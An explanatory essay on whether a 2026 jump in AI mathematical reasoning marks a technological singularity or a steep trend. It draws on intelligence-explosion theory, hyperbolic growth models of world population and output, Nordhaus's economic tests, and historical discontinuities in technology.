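# Does a jump in AI's specialist reasoning signal a singularity or a steep trend?

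## What a singularity is, and how it differs from a steep trend

In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and AI systems settled several other long-open problems within days of the proof. Commentators asked whether this was the start of a technological singularity or, in the words of VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), "simply the industrialization of theoretical research". The question is whether AI progress has begun to speed itself up or is continuing an already steep trend.

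In writing about technology, a singularity is growth that keeps speeding itself up until forecasts from past trends fail. The stricter mathematical meaning is a point at which a quantity would become infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. The usual explanation for how a technological singularity might happen is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. A steep trend doesn't require this feedback. AI can surpass human experts in one field after another, and upset many people's plans, while still improving at a rate that anyone could have predicted from the past few years of data.

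The two can look alike for a long time. It doesn't help that people use the one word for several different things.

### What people have meant by the word

The oldest use of the term is about the limits of prediction. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam devoted one sentence to the idea, gave no date and did not mention machines.

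Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the singularity to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that their arrival would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science-fiction writers were already finding that they could not see past that point. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. So he extrapolated an ordinary trend up to the point where he expected extrapolation to stop working. He also described what would happen if the singularity did not come. Hardware curves would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and the world would have some very powerful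 computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the runaway in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a widely quoted passage, which Vinge also quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He expected such machines to design all later machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

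The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out Good's argument in more detail. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense of the word (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's recursion whether or not anything goes to infinity. Chalmers finds that the argument depends mostly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that assumption fails, the recursion can continue forever with little total improvement. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21% in total, however many generations follow.

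The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularize the word, uses it in yet another sense. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, when technology appears to be expanding at infinite speed. He writes, "From a mathematical perspective, there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite. Kurzweil (2001) makes the same point in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he also presents the data that persuaded him. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. From curves like this, he concluded that computers would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s.

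Kurzweil's singularity is a steep trend with a date for when unaided people can no longer keep up. That date depends on people's abilities as well as on the curve. A plain exponential has no special point. From anywhere on the curve, the past looks flat and the future looks vertical, and the apparent bend moves if someone rescales the axes.

Chalmers quotes an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed diverges, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and AI systems running on those computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series of doublings adds up to four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would keep speed finite, though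 perhaps not before speed and intelligence had gone far beyond human levels.

Much of the argument in late 2026 is between people who mean different things by "singularity". In September the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the Singularity "has already started", only very unevenly. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, asks whether the past few weeks of news, sent back twenty years, would have looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. He thinks it would. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, reaches a similar verdict from six days of results in November. Both are close to Vinge's sense. Aaronson's test measures how surprised a well-informed person of 2006 would be, so a large enough one-off gain would pass it even if progress then fell back to its old pace. VentureBeat wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but that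 this is not yet a post-human Singularity, because human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. That reservation is closer to asking whether Good's loop has closed. None of the three bases the case on a curve heading for infinity.

### Exponential, superexponential, hyperbolic

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis, where each step up is a doubling. Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so the line bends upward. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite stretch of time.

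One equation covers most of the cases that modellers use. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from it. Let A be some measure of how capable AI is. Then the speed at which A grows is

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

where k is a constant and the exponent p sets how strongly the present level of A feeds its own growth. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows, and the curve is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1 the growth is slower than exponential; p = ½ gives a quadratic. If p is above 1, by however little, A reaches infinity on a date that one can calculate.

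In early data, growth toward a singularity can be hard to tell from a steady exponential trend. Suppose two quantities both start at 1. One doubles every 12 months. The other also takes 12 months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before (12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, then 6.1). The steady quantity doubles twice in 24 months and the accelerating one in 21.6. Measurements of AI progress depend on when companies release models and which tests people run, so they are easily noisy enough to hide that gap of about ten weeks. Yet the accelerating quantity's doubling times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so it becomes infinite at month 60.

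| Months elapsed | Doubles every 12 months | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 36 | 8 | 17 |
| 48 | 16 | 148 |
| 54 | 23 | about 1,300 |
| 60 | 32 | infinite |

(The right-hand column follows the smooth curve through those doublings, which corresponds to p of about 1.32.)

At month 22, there are at least three reasonable readings of the accelerating data alone. Perhaps the quantity doubles every 10.8 months and the difference between the two doublings was noise. Perhaps the doubling time fell once, from 12 months to 9.6, and will stay there. Or perhaps it will keep falling. The third doubling would end at month 32.4, 31.2 or 29.3 respectively, so even another full doubling may not show which reading is right.

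Shrinking doubling times alone do not guarantee a singularity either. Suppose the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, each being 12 months divided by its place in the sequence. Ten doublings take about 35 months, compared with 54 in the 20% example. But the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … grows without limit, so there is no date at which the quantity becomes infinite. By month 60, when the curve in the 20% example becomes infinite, this one has completed 82 doublings and is still finite. Ord points out that there is a whole class of curves between the exponential and the hyperbolic, which modellers tend to miss because their standard equation skips it. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, belongs to this class.

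People can use a hyperbolic model without believing in a literal infinity, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in one. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before the critical date, just as exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. A hyperbola could still be the best description of a short period in which capabilities rise by several orders of magnitude.

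Ord is cautious mainly because of what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. True divergence requires this to shrink towards zero. In the 20% example, the eighth doubling already has to fit into two and a half months, but training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Chan and colleagues add that developers may get round this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. It is unclear how far that can go.

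It is also unclear what exactly is doubling, because intelligence has no natural unit. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the explosion argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, such as its logarithm, on which it fails. Test scores have the same problem, since a system that scores 80% is not twice as clever in any useful sense as one that scores 40%. Claims about the shape of a curve mean most when the quantity has real units, like hours of human work or the computation needed to reach a given result. For this reason, recent models often use the efficiency of AI software instead of its intelligence, and Ord remarks that, strictly speaking, they describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion.

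### Jumps and changes of pace

A discontinuity is a sudden gain worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a score had been rising by 2 points a year and a single new model raises it by 20, the gain equals ten years of progress.

What comes after the jump matters more than the jump itself. If the score goes back to rising 2 points a year, the event was a level shift, a one-off jump after which the old rate of progress resumes. On a chart, the trend line breaks, moves up and continues parallel to its old path. If the score instead rises by 6 points a year from then on, there has been a slope change, a lasting move from one steady rate of progress to a faster steady rate. A slope change can also happen without a jump, in which case the line has a kink but no break.

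A discontinuity, a level shift or a slope change is not by itself a singularity. A discontinuity may have a cause that cannot repeat, such as a new method or a sudden increase in spending. After a level shift, the old forecasts work again from a higher base. After a slope change, the old forecasts fail, perhaps badly, but forecasters can fit a new line to the new data and continue. In a singularity, each new line they fit fails too.

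A hyperbolic curve is smooth until its critical date, so the absence of a jump is no evidence against an intelligence explosion. In its first years, an explosion might look like a trend running a little ahead of schedule or, if measurements are sparse, like one change in slope followed later by another.

### When software does the research

The mechanism that might keep shortening the doubling time is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. They concentrate on software because a better program can be used in further research almost immediately, while better chips have to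 be manufactured first.

However, ideas tend to get harder to find, which slows progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from web-scraped training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Those gains were fairly easy, and researchers can't make them again.

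The balance between the two forces depends on a number that economists call the returns to research, or r, which is the number of doublings in AI software gained from one doubling of all research effort to date. (Ord uses r for the exponent p above, a different quantity, but the threshold is 1 for both.) The definition counts all effort to date, not just this year's, because new technology builds on earlier work. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out that a laboratory doesn't double its technology overnight by doubling its staff.

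Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Three values of r show what follows:

- With r equal to 1, each doubling of the software requires a doubling of all effort to date, so each doubling takes twice as much new work as the last one. The workforce has also doubled. The two cancel, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
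- With r equal to 2, effort to date needs to grow by only 41% for the software to double. Each doubling takes 41% more new work than the last, but the workforce is 100% bigger, so the time falls by 29%. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model diverges at about month 41.
- With r equal to ½, effort to date has to quadruple for each doubling. That is four times the new work for twice the workforce, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Progress continues, ever more slowly.

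In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The earlier example, in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says growth on fixed hardware is hyperbolic when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1, where λ is the gain from adding researchers (less than one for one if they get in each other's way) and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The researcher Tom Davidson named this case a "software-only singularity". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes the same requirement in its definition of a software intelligence explosion, in which the growth rate must keep rising by a sustained proportion with each doubling of the technology. This excludes even double exponential growth, because its growth rate rises by a smaller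 proportion with each successive doubling.

Acceleration lasts only as long as r stays above 1, and r may well fall as a field matures, so a value above 1 does not predict that acceleration will continue. The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on are above 1, with wide uncertainty, but *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objects that the data and models behind such work are flawed.

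The calculation also assumes that AI has taken over the research completely. If people still do some of it, the outcome depends on uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective output of human researchers, and on whether that factor keeps growing. Suppose research effort was already growing at a steady rate, and AI doubles everyone's output once and no further. Total effort to date gradually climbs to twice what it would otherwise have been. Progress is faster during that climb, then returns to its old pace with software r doublings ahead of the old trend. An explosion therefore needs an uplift that rises with each generation of AI, because a fixed uplift, even a large one, eventually produces only a level shift.

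The other assumption is that computing power won't hold research back. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million AI researchers with no computing power for them might not achieve much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how much depends on whether extra thinking can substitute for extra computation. If it can do so easily, hyperbolic growth on fixed hardware looks at least possible. If it can't, fixed hardware limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require existing software to make new software so much easier to find that growth would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. That condition looks very demanding, since humans did AI research for decades without an explosion.

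### What to ask of a particular jump

Most of the AI systems behind the recent gains are reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts towards whatever scored well. The attempts must be scored millions of times with little effort, which is possible for verifiable tasks because a computer can check their answers automatically. Examples include writing a program that comes with tests, or writing a mathematical proof in the language of Lean, software that checks every logical step.

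Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to fast feedback of this kind, and say it is unclear how widely the approach generalises. AI research is fairly well suited to this approach, because an AI agent can change code, run it and see whether the result improved. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive.

A leap in AI's mathematical ability would be a sign of an intelligence explosion only if its ability to do AI research were rising too. Chalmers distinguishes self-amplifying capacities from the capacities that people happen to care about. A capacity is self-amplifying if being better at it makes one better at building systems that are good at it, and his example is programming. Any other capacity explodes only to the extent that it correlates with a self-amplifying one. Proving theorems does not in itself build a better AI, so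 mathematical ability could improve at a record pace without an intelligence explosion.

A few questions help considerably in distinguishing a singularity from a steep trend, whether the subject is a population forecast from 1960 or a proof from 2026.

- What did the earlier trend predict? A jump is only a jump relative to some line, and the general astonishment is a poor substitute for one. Sometimes a forecast from old data already ran close to the new result.
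- How large was the jump, counted in years of progress at the old rate?
- Did the faster pace last? A return to the old rate means a level shift, and a new steady rate means a slope change. Only a pace that goes on quickening over several doublings points towards a singularity.
- What caused it? New methods, more computers and more money can all bend a curve upward for a while, but somebody has to keep supplying them. An intelligence explosion requires AI's own contribution to research to be doing the work, and to be growing.
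- Did it spread to other kinds of work? If the gain stopped at verifiable tasks, cheap checking probably explains a good deal of it. A spread to the messier parts of AI research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, would count for much more than another solved problem in mathematics.

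## World population and output: fitted curves that pointed to a date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates and extended it. The extended curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which made that date a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. The date has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people and many governments that worry about low birth rates.

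### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, and this works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and cooperate, so perhaps a larger population is better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate rises with its size. A population like that grows hyperbolically. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the hyperbola that came closest to them:

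N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

- N is the number of people alive in year t.
- 2026.87 is the critical date, when N becomes infinite. The authors gave a margin of 5.5 years either way.
- 179 billion sets the scale. It is the population that the curve reaches one year before the critical date.
- The exponent 0.990 sets how sharply the curve rises. It is so close to 1 that halving the time left roughly doubles the population.

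Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before. In the general equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, this means p is about 2. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on this pattern a population that doubled about every 30 years in 1960 would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The exact day was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. But the fit was serious. The curve typically missed the population estimates by only about 7%, across two millennia that included several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and his co-authors also calculated that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have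 predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the formula with what happened. The actual figures are rounded modern estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Next doubling, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 34 years |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 | 26 years |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 14 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.5 years |

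For three decades after publication, world population exceeded the formula's predictions. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the critical date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

However, the growth rate fell below the formula's long before the total population did. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) reports that world population grew by an average of 1.8% a year in the 1950s, 2.0% in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. The formula's growth rate in the middle of those decades is 1.4%, 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4%. Real growth was therefore faster than the formula's at first, level with it in the mid-1970s and clearly slower by the 1980s. The totals stayed close because the population had built up a lead over the formula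 and took about twenty years to lose it. When the two totals finally crossed, the formula had population growing at 3% a year, about twice the real rate, so anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was most accurate at about the time it failed.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen's criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to do so. This is true of the equation, in which the growth rate can only rise as the population rises, but it is less fair to the article. The authors wrote that society would have to control its numbers with a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, and that this meant cutting the average family to just over two children, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues from this discussion that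 von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some limit to intervene. The authors had identified family size as the variable that would change, but they could not predict from the curve when it would fall, or that it would fall without any official mechanism to keep the population at a chosen level.

### Why the fit was good for so long

Von Foerster and colleagues offered little explanation for their curve beyond the idea of cooperation. Kremer supplied an economic one, in two steps.

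The first step in the argument is that more people have more ideas. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of them, and an invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.

The second step comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology produced more food, so more children survived, and population grew until income per person fell back to near subsistence. Population therefore grew in line with technology. Together, the two steps make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which produces the hyperbola of 1960.

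Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years. Population growth was about half a percentage point higher per year for each additional billion people. Population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates over 37 periods, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. The figures for ancient populations are rough, but the acceleration is too large to be an artefact. Growth averaged about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about 0.07% from then to 1600.

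Technology might have sped up over time for reasons unrelated to population, so Kremer also compared regions that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from each other. If more people make more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The probability of five regions falling into that order by chance is 1 in 120.

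The comparison covers only five regions, and Kremer's model predicts their ranking better than their actual numbers. When he set the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, against an estimated 0.36. Still, the evidence makes it hard to dismiss the hyperbola as a coincidence.

Kremer's theory also explains why the hyperbola had to end. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. At low incomes, extra income leads to more surviving children, but at high incomes people have fewer, partly because education and better-paid work make time more valuable. Better technology then raises population growth by less and eventually lowers it. Population growth can therefore slow without famine or collapse, even while technology keeps improving.

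This explanation came after growth had already slowed, and even then the statistics were ambiguous. Kremer's preferred test found little evidence of a break in 1970, although a cruder version did find one. He believed in the break mainly because he knew that higher incomes had pushed growth below the trend line, whereas wars and epidemics had caused the earlier shortfalls.

### The same curve for the world economy

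Economic output kept growing quickly even after population growth slowed. It had also followed a hyperbola, but a steeper one. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), world output rose roughly with the square of population between the year 1 and 1973, because production per person above subsistence also grew with the number of people. In the year 1, that surplus was about $44 per person, on top of $400 for subsistence.

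In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) extended the analysis to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, during which gross world product rose from an estimated $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. He preferred output to population because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate.

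Roodman also wanted to allow for luck. A plain hyperbola treats events like the Black Death as errors around a smooth path. In his model, growth at each moment depends on the current level of output plus a random shock. Each shock has lasting effects because it changes the level from which later growth starts. The mathematics comes from the pricing of financial options. Roodman fitted the model to the data, then ran it 10,000 times from the Stone Age and another 10,000 times from 2019.

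Roodman's fitted model made infinite output all but certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. It put the chance that output never explodes at 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible.

The theory behind the model is fairly conventional. Roodman's example is an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Suppose it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would have doubled each generation. Standard growth models avoid explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a constant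 rate, whatever the economy does.

Roodman calls his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but cautions, "That and a dollar will buy you an apple." He tested it by fitting it only to data before a given year and comparing the next observation with its forecasts. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of those forecasts, so the model did not predict the industrial revolution. The four observations since 1990 were all low, so recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

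The date also implies much faster growth in the near future. Roodman's simpler curve, which leaves out randomness, reaches $500 trillion in 2037. To get there from its 2019 level, the world economy would have to double about every six and a half years, while the last doubling before 2019 took 19 years.

Like other users of hyperbolic models, Roodman does not expect a literal infinity, because some factor the model neglects would start to matter first. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He takes the exercise as evidence that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and thinks that if the old pattern resumes, AI is the most plausible cause. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), keeps the median date of 2047. It contrasts that date with the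 more common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

### Which link broke

The fall in fertility that ended the population curve probably also explains the low observations since 1990. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output has accelerated over 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150. Falling fertility resolves this apparent conflict. While more output led to more people, the feedback loop was complete and growth sped up. Once people stopped having more children as they got richer, output could still fund machines and research, but it no longer increased the number of researchers through population growth.

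*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, gives a more exact version of the argument. New ideas become harder to find, so even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. For growth to accelerate, output must feed back into population. On this view, the lack of acceleration since about 1880 is unsurprising.

It also shows why AI could matter so much. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, more output would again buy more researchers. Ten thousand years of economic data cannot show whether this has happened, so the evidence has to come from AI itself. Roodman acknowledges that his model cannot distinguish a permanent slowdown from a long pause.

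A fitted hyperbola describes a feedback loop only while the loop holds. It can't predict when a link in the loop will break, because it is fitted to data from when the links were intact. A narrow margin of error doesn't help much. The 5.5-year margin from 1960 and Roodman's 16-year margin both measure uncertainty about a curve's details, assuming it is the right kind of curve. The same limits apply to the hyperbolas that people now fit to AI scores. Kremer's theory did better than the curve because it specified the links, so people could check each one.

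### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed checks of this sort in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The singularity he describes doesn't require self-improving AI. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* quotes an example from an earlier version of the paper. In the example, the number of workers stays constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Businesses can replace workers with computers fairly easily, so capital takes a growing share of income. Economic growth then accelerates, even though the rate of innovation never changes.

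An economy approaching runaway growth should show several signs first. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs from the 2021 paper and now tracks three of them each month. The last column gives its readings for 1 July 2026.

| What Nordhaus measured | If growth were about to run away | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Cheaper capital would take a larger share of spending | No reading |
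| Productivity growth | It would rise | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | It would rise | Still rising |
| Capital relative to output | It would rise, perhaps ever faster | No reading |
| Information technology's share of capital | It would rise | Mostly rising |
| Productivity gains missing from official accounts | They would rise | No reading |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In the earlier version, which used a slightly different list of tests, the data passed two of the six and had the wrong sign on the other four. The favourable evidence was the growing weight of capital and of information technology, but at the pace he measured, a singularity was still a century or more away.

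Some of the tests are open to dispute. The Stanford group left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio would rise if machines multiplied before they raised output much, but it would fall in true runaway growth, because each machine would produce more and more. The other two omissions are harder to dispute because nobody has timely and reliable figures for them.

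The group added its own measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. In July 2026 it saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six measures as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation, and two as strong evidence, namely capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

Even those two indicators provide little evidence of acceleration. To rate an indicator, the group simulates how it might have moved if its trend had stopped in 2010, and counts a reading in the top 5% of those simulations as strong evidence. An indicator that kept rising at its old pace can therefore qualify. The group describes both of these as continuing their historical upward trends, which is also what a steep trend would look like. Output growth and productivity growth, the more direct signs of a runaway, were still near their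 usual levels. These measures would change only after an acceleration had spread through the economy, so they can't rule out one that had so far stayed inside AI research.

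## Abrupt jumps in earlier technologies and in computer Go

World population and economic output followed fairly smooth curves. AI has more often advanced in steps, with one system suddenly far ahead of everything before it. Other technologies have taken steps like this, so even a big one does not necessarily mean that a singularity has started. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, spent several years collecting and measuring examples of such steps.

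### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for abrupt jumps in past trends. To find candidates, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). This produced about ninety suggestions, about fifty of which they never started or never finished investigating. For the rest, they chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could gin in a day, and compiled a history of record values. They ended up with 38 trends (37 in some summaries).

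They measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units.

A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. A researcher also called a jump robust if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. This test matters because gaps in the record produce jumps by themselves. Estimates of European book production, for example, come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the trend is unremarkable.

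A search for abrupt jumps in earlier technologies found 63 events that were each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
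| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
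| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Of the other 53 events, five were definite departures from trend worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 occurred in trends too short or noisy for anyone to be sure.

Some famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no jump in any syphilis statistic the researchers could find, because treatment was already improving quickly. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was only two years long. In chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump larger than four years between 1984 and 2018.

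Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, and improving more quickly than ships, but couldn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did, in 1919, the record speed quadrupled because it reflected many years of improvement at once. Grace thinks people could likewise have predicted the missile jump by watching the speed of rockets. A famous unsolved problem in mathematics is a similar threshold, because a system's ability may rise steadily for years while its score on that problem stays at zero.

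### Two jumps and what followed them

Explosives improved very slowly for most of their history. The usual measure is the number of kilograms of TNT that matches one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800, and the best chemical explosive scored 1.85 in 1942, a doubling about every 600 years. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. This was about 2,400 times the previous record, or a little over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to 7,000 years and reports that other reasonable trend lines still give more than 3,000.

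Explosives improved much faster after the jump to nuclear weapons. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT. That was a further 1,100-fold gain in 15 years, or a doubling every 18 months. This pace could not have lasted long, because another 15 years of it would have required bombs to turn about a quarter of their mass into energy, and nuclear fusion converts less than 1%. The jump started a period of rapid progress towards a new, much higher limit.

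Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,400. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* puts nuclear bombing at roughly the cost of conventional firebombing during the war, but at about a tenth of it by 1950.

The sudden improvement in explosives came partly from money, since the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But nuclear reactions also release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with no alternatives in between, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are often thinking of the chain reaction inside a pile of uranium, which does very little below a critical mass and grows out of control above it. They use the chain reaction as an analogy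 for recursive self-improvement, but the sudden improvement in explosives is a separate fact and doesn't support that analogy.

By contrast, nobody built on the jump in size made by the *Great Eastern*, a ship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared her with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, whose tonnage had doubled about every 160 years since 1637. She was six times as large as the biggest of them in 1855, which put her about 400 years ahead of the trend. She never filled her holds, lost money for years, and ended up laying telegraph cables, including the second transatlantic one in the table.

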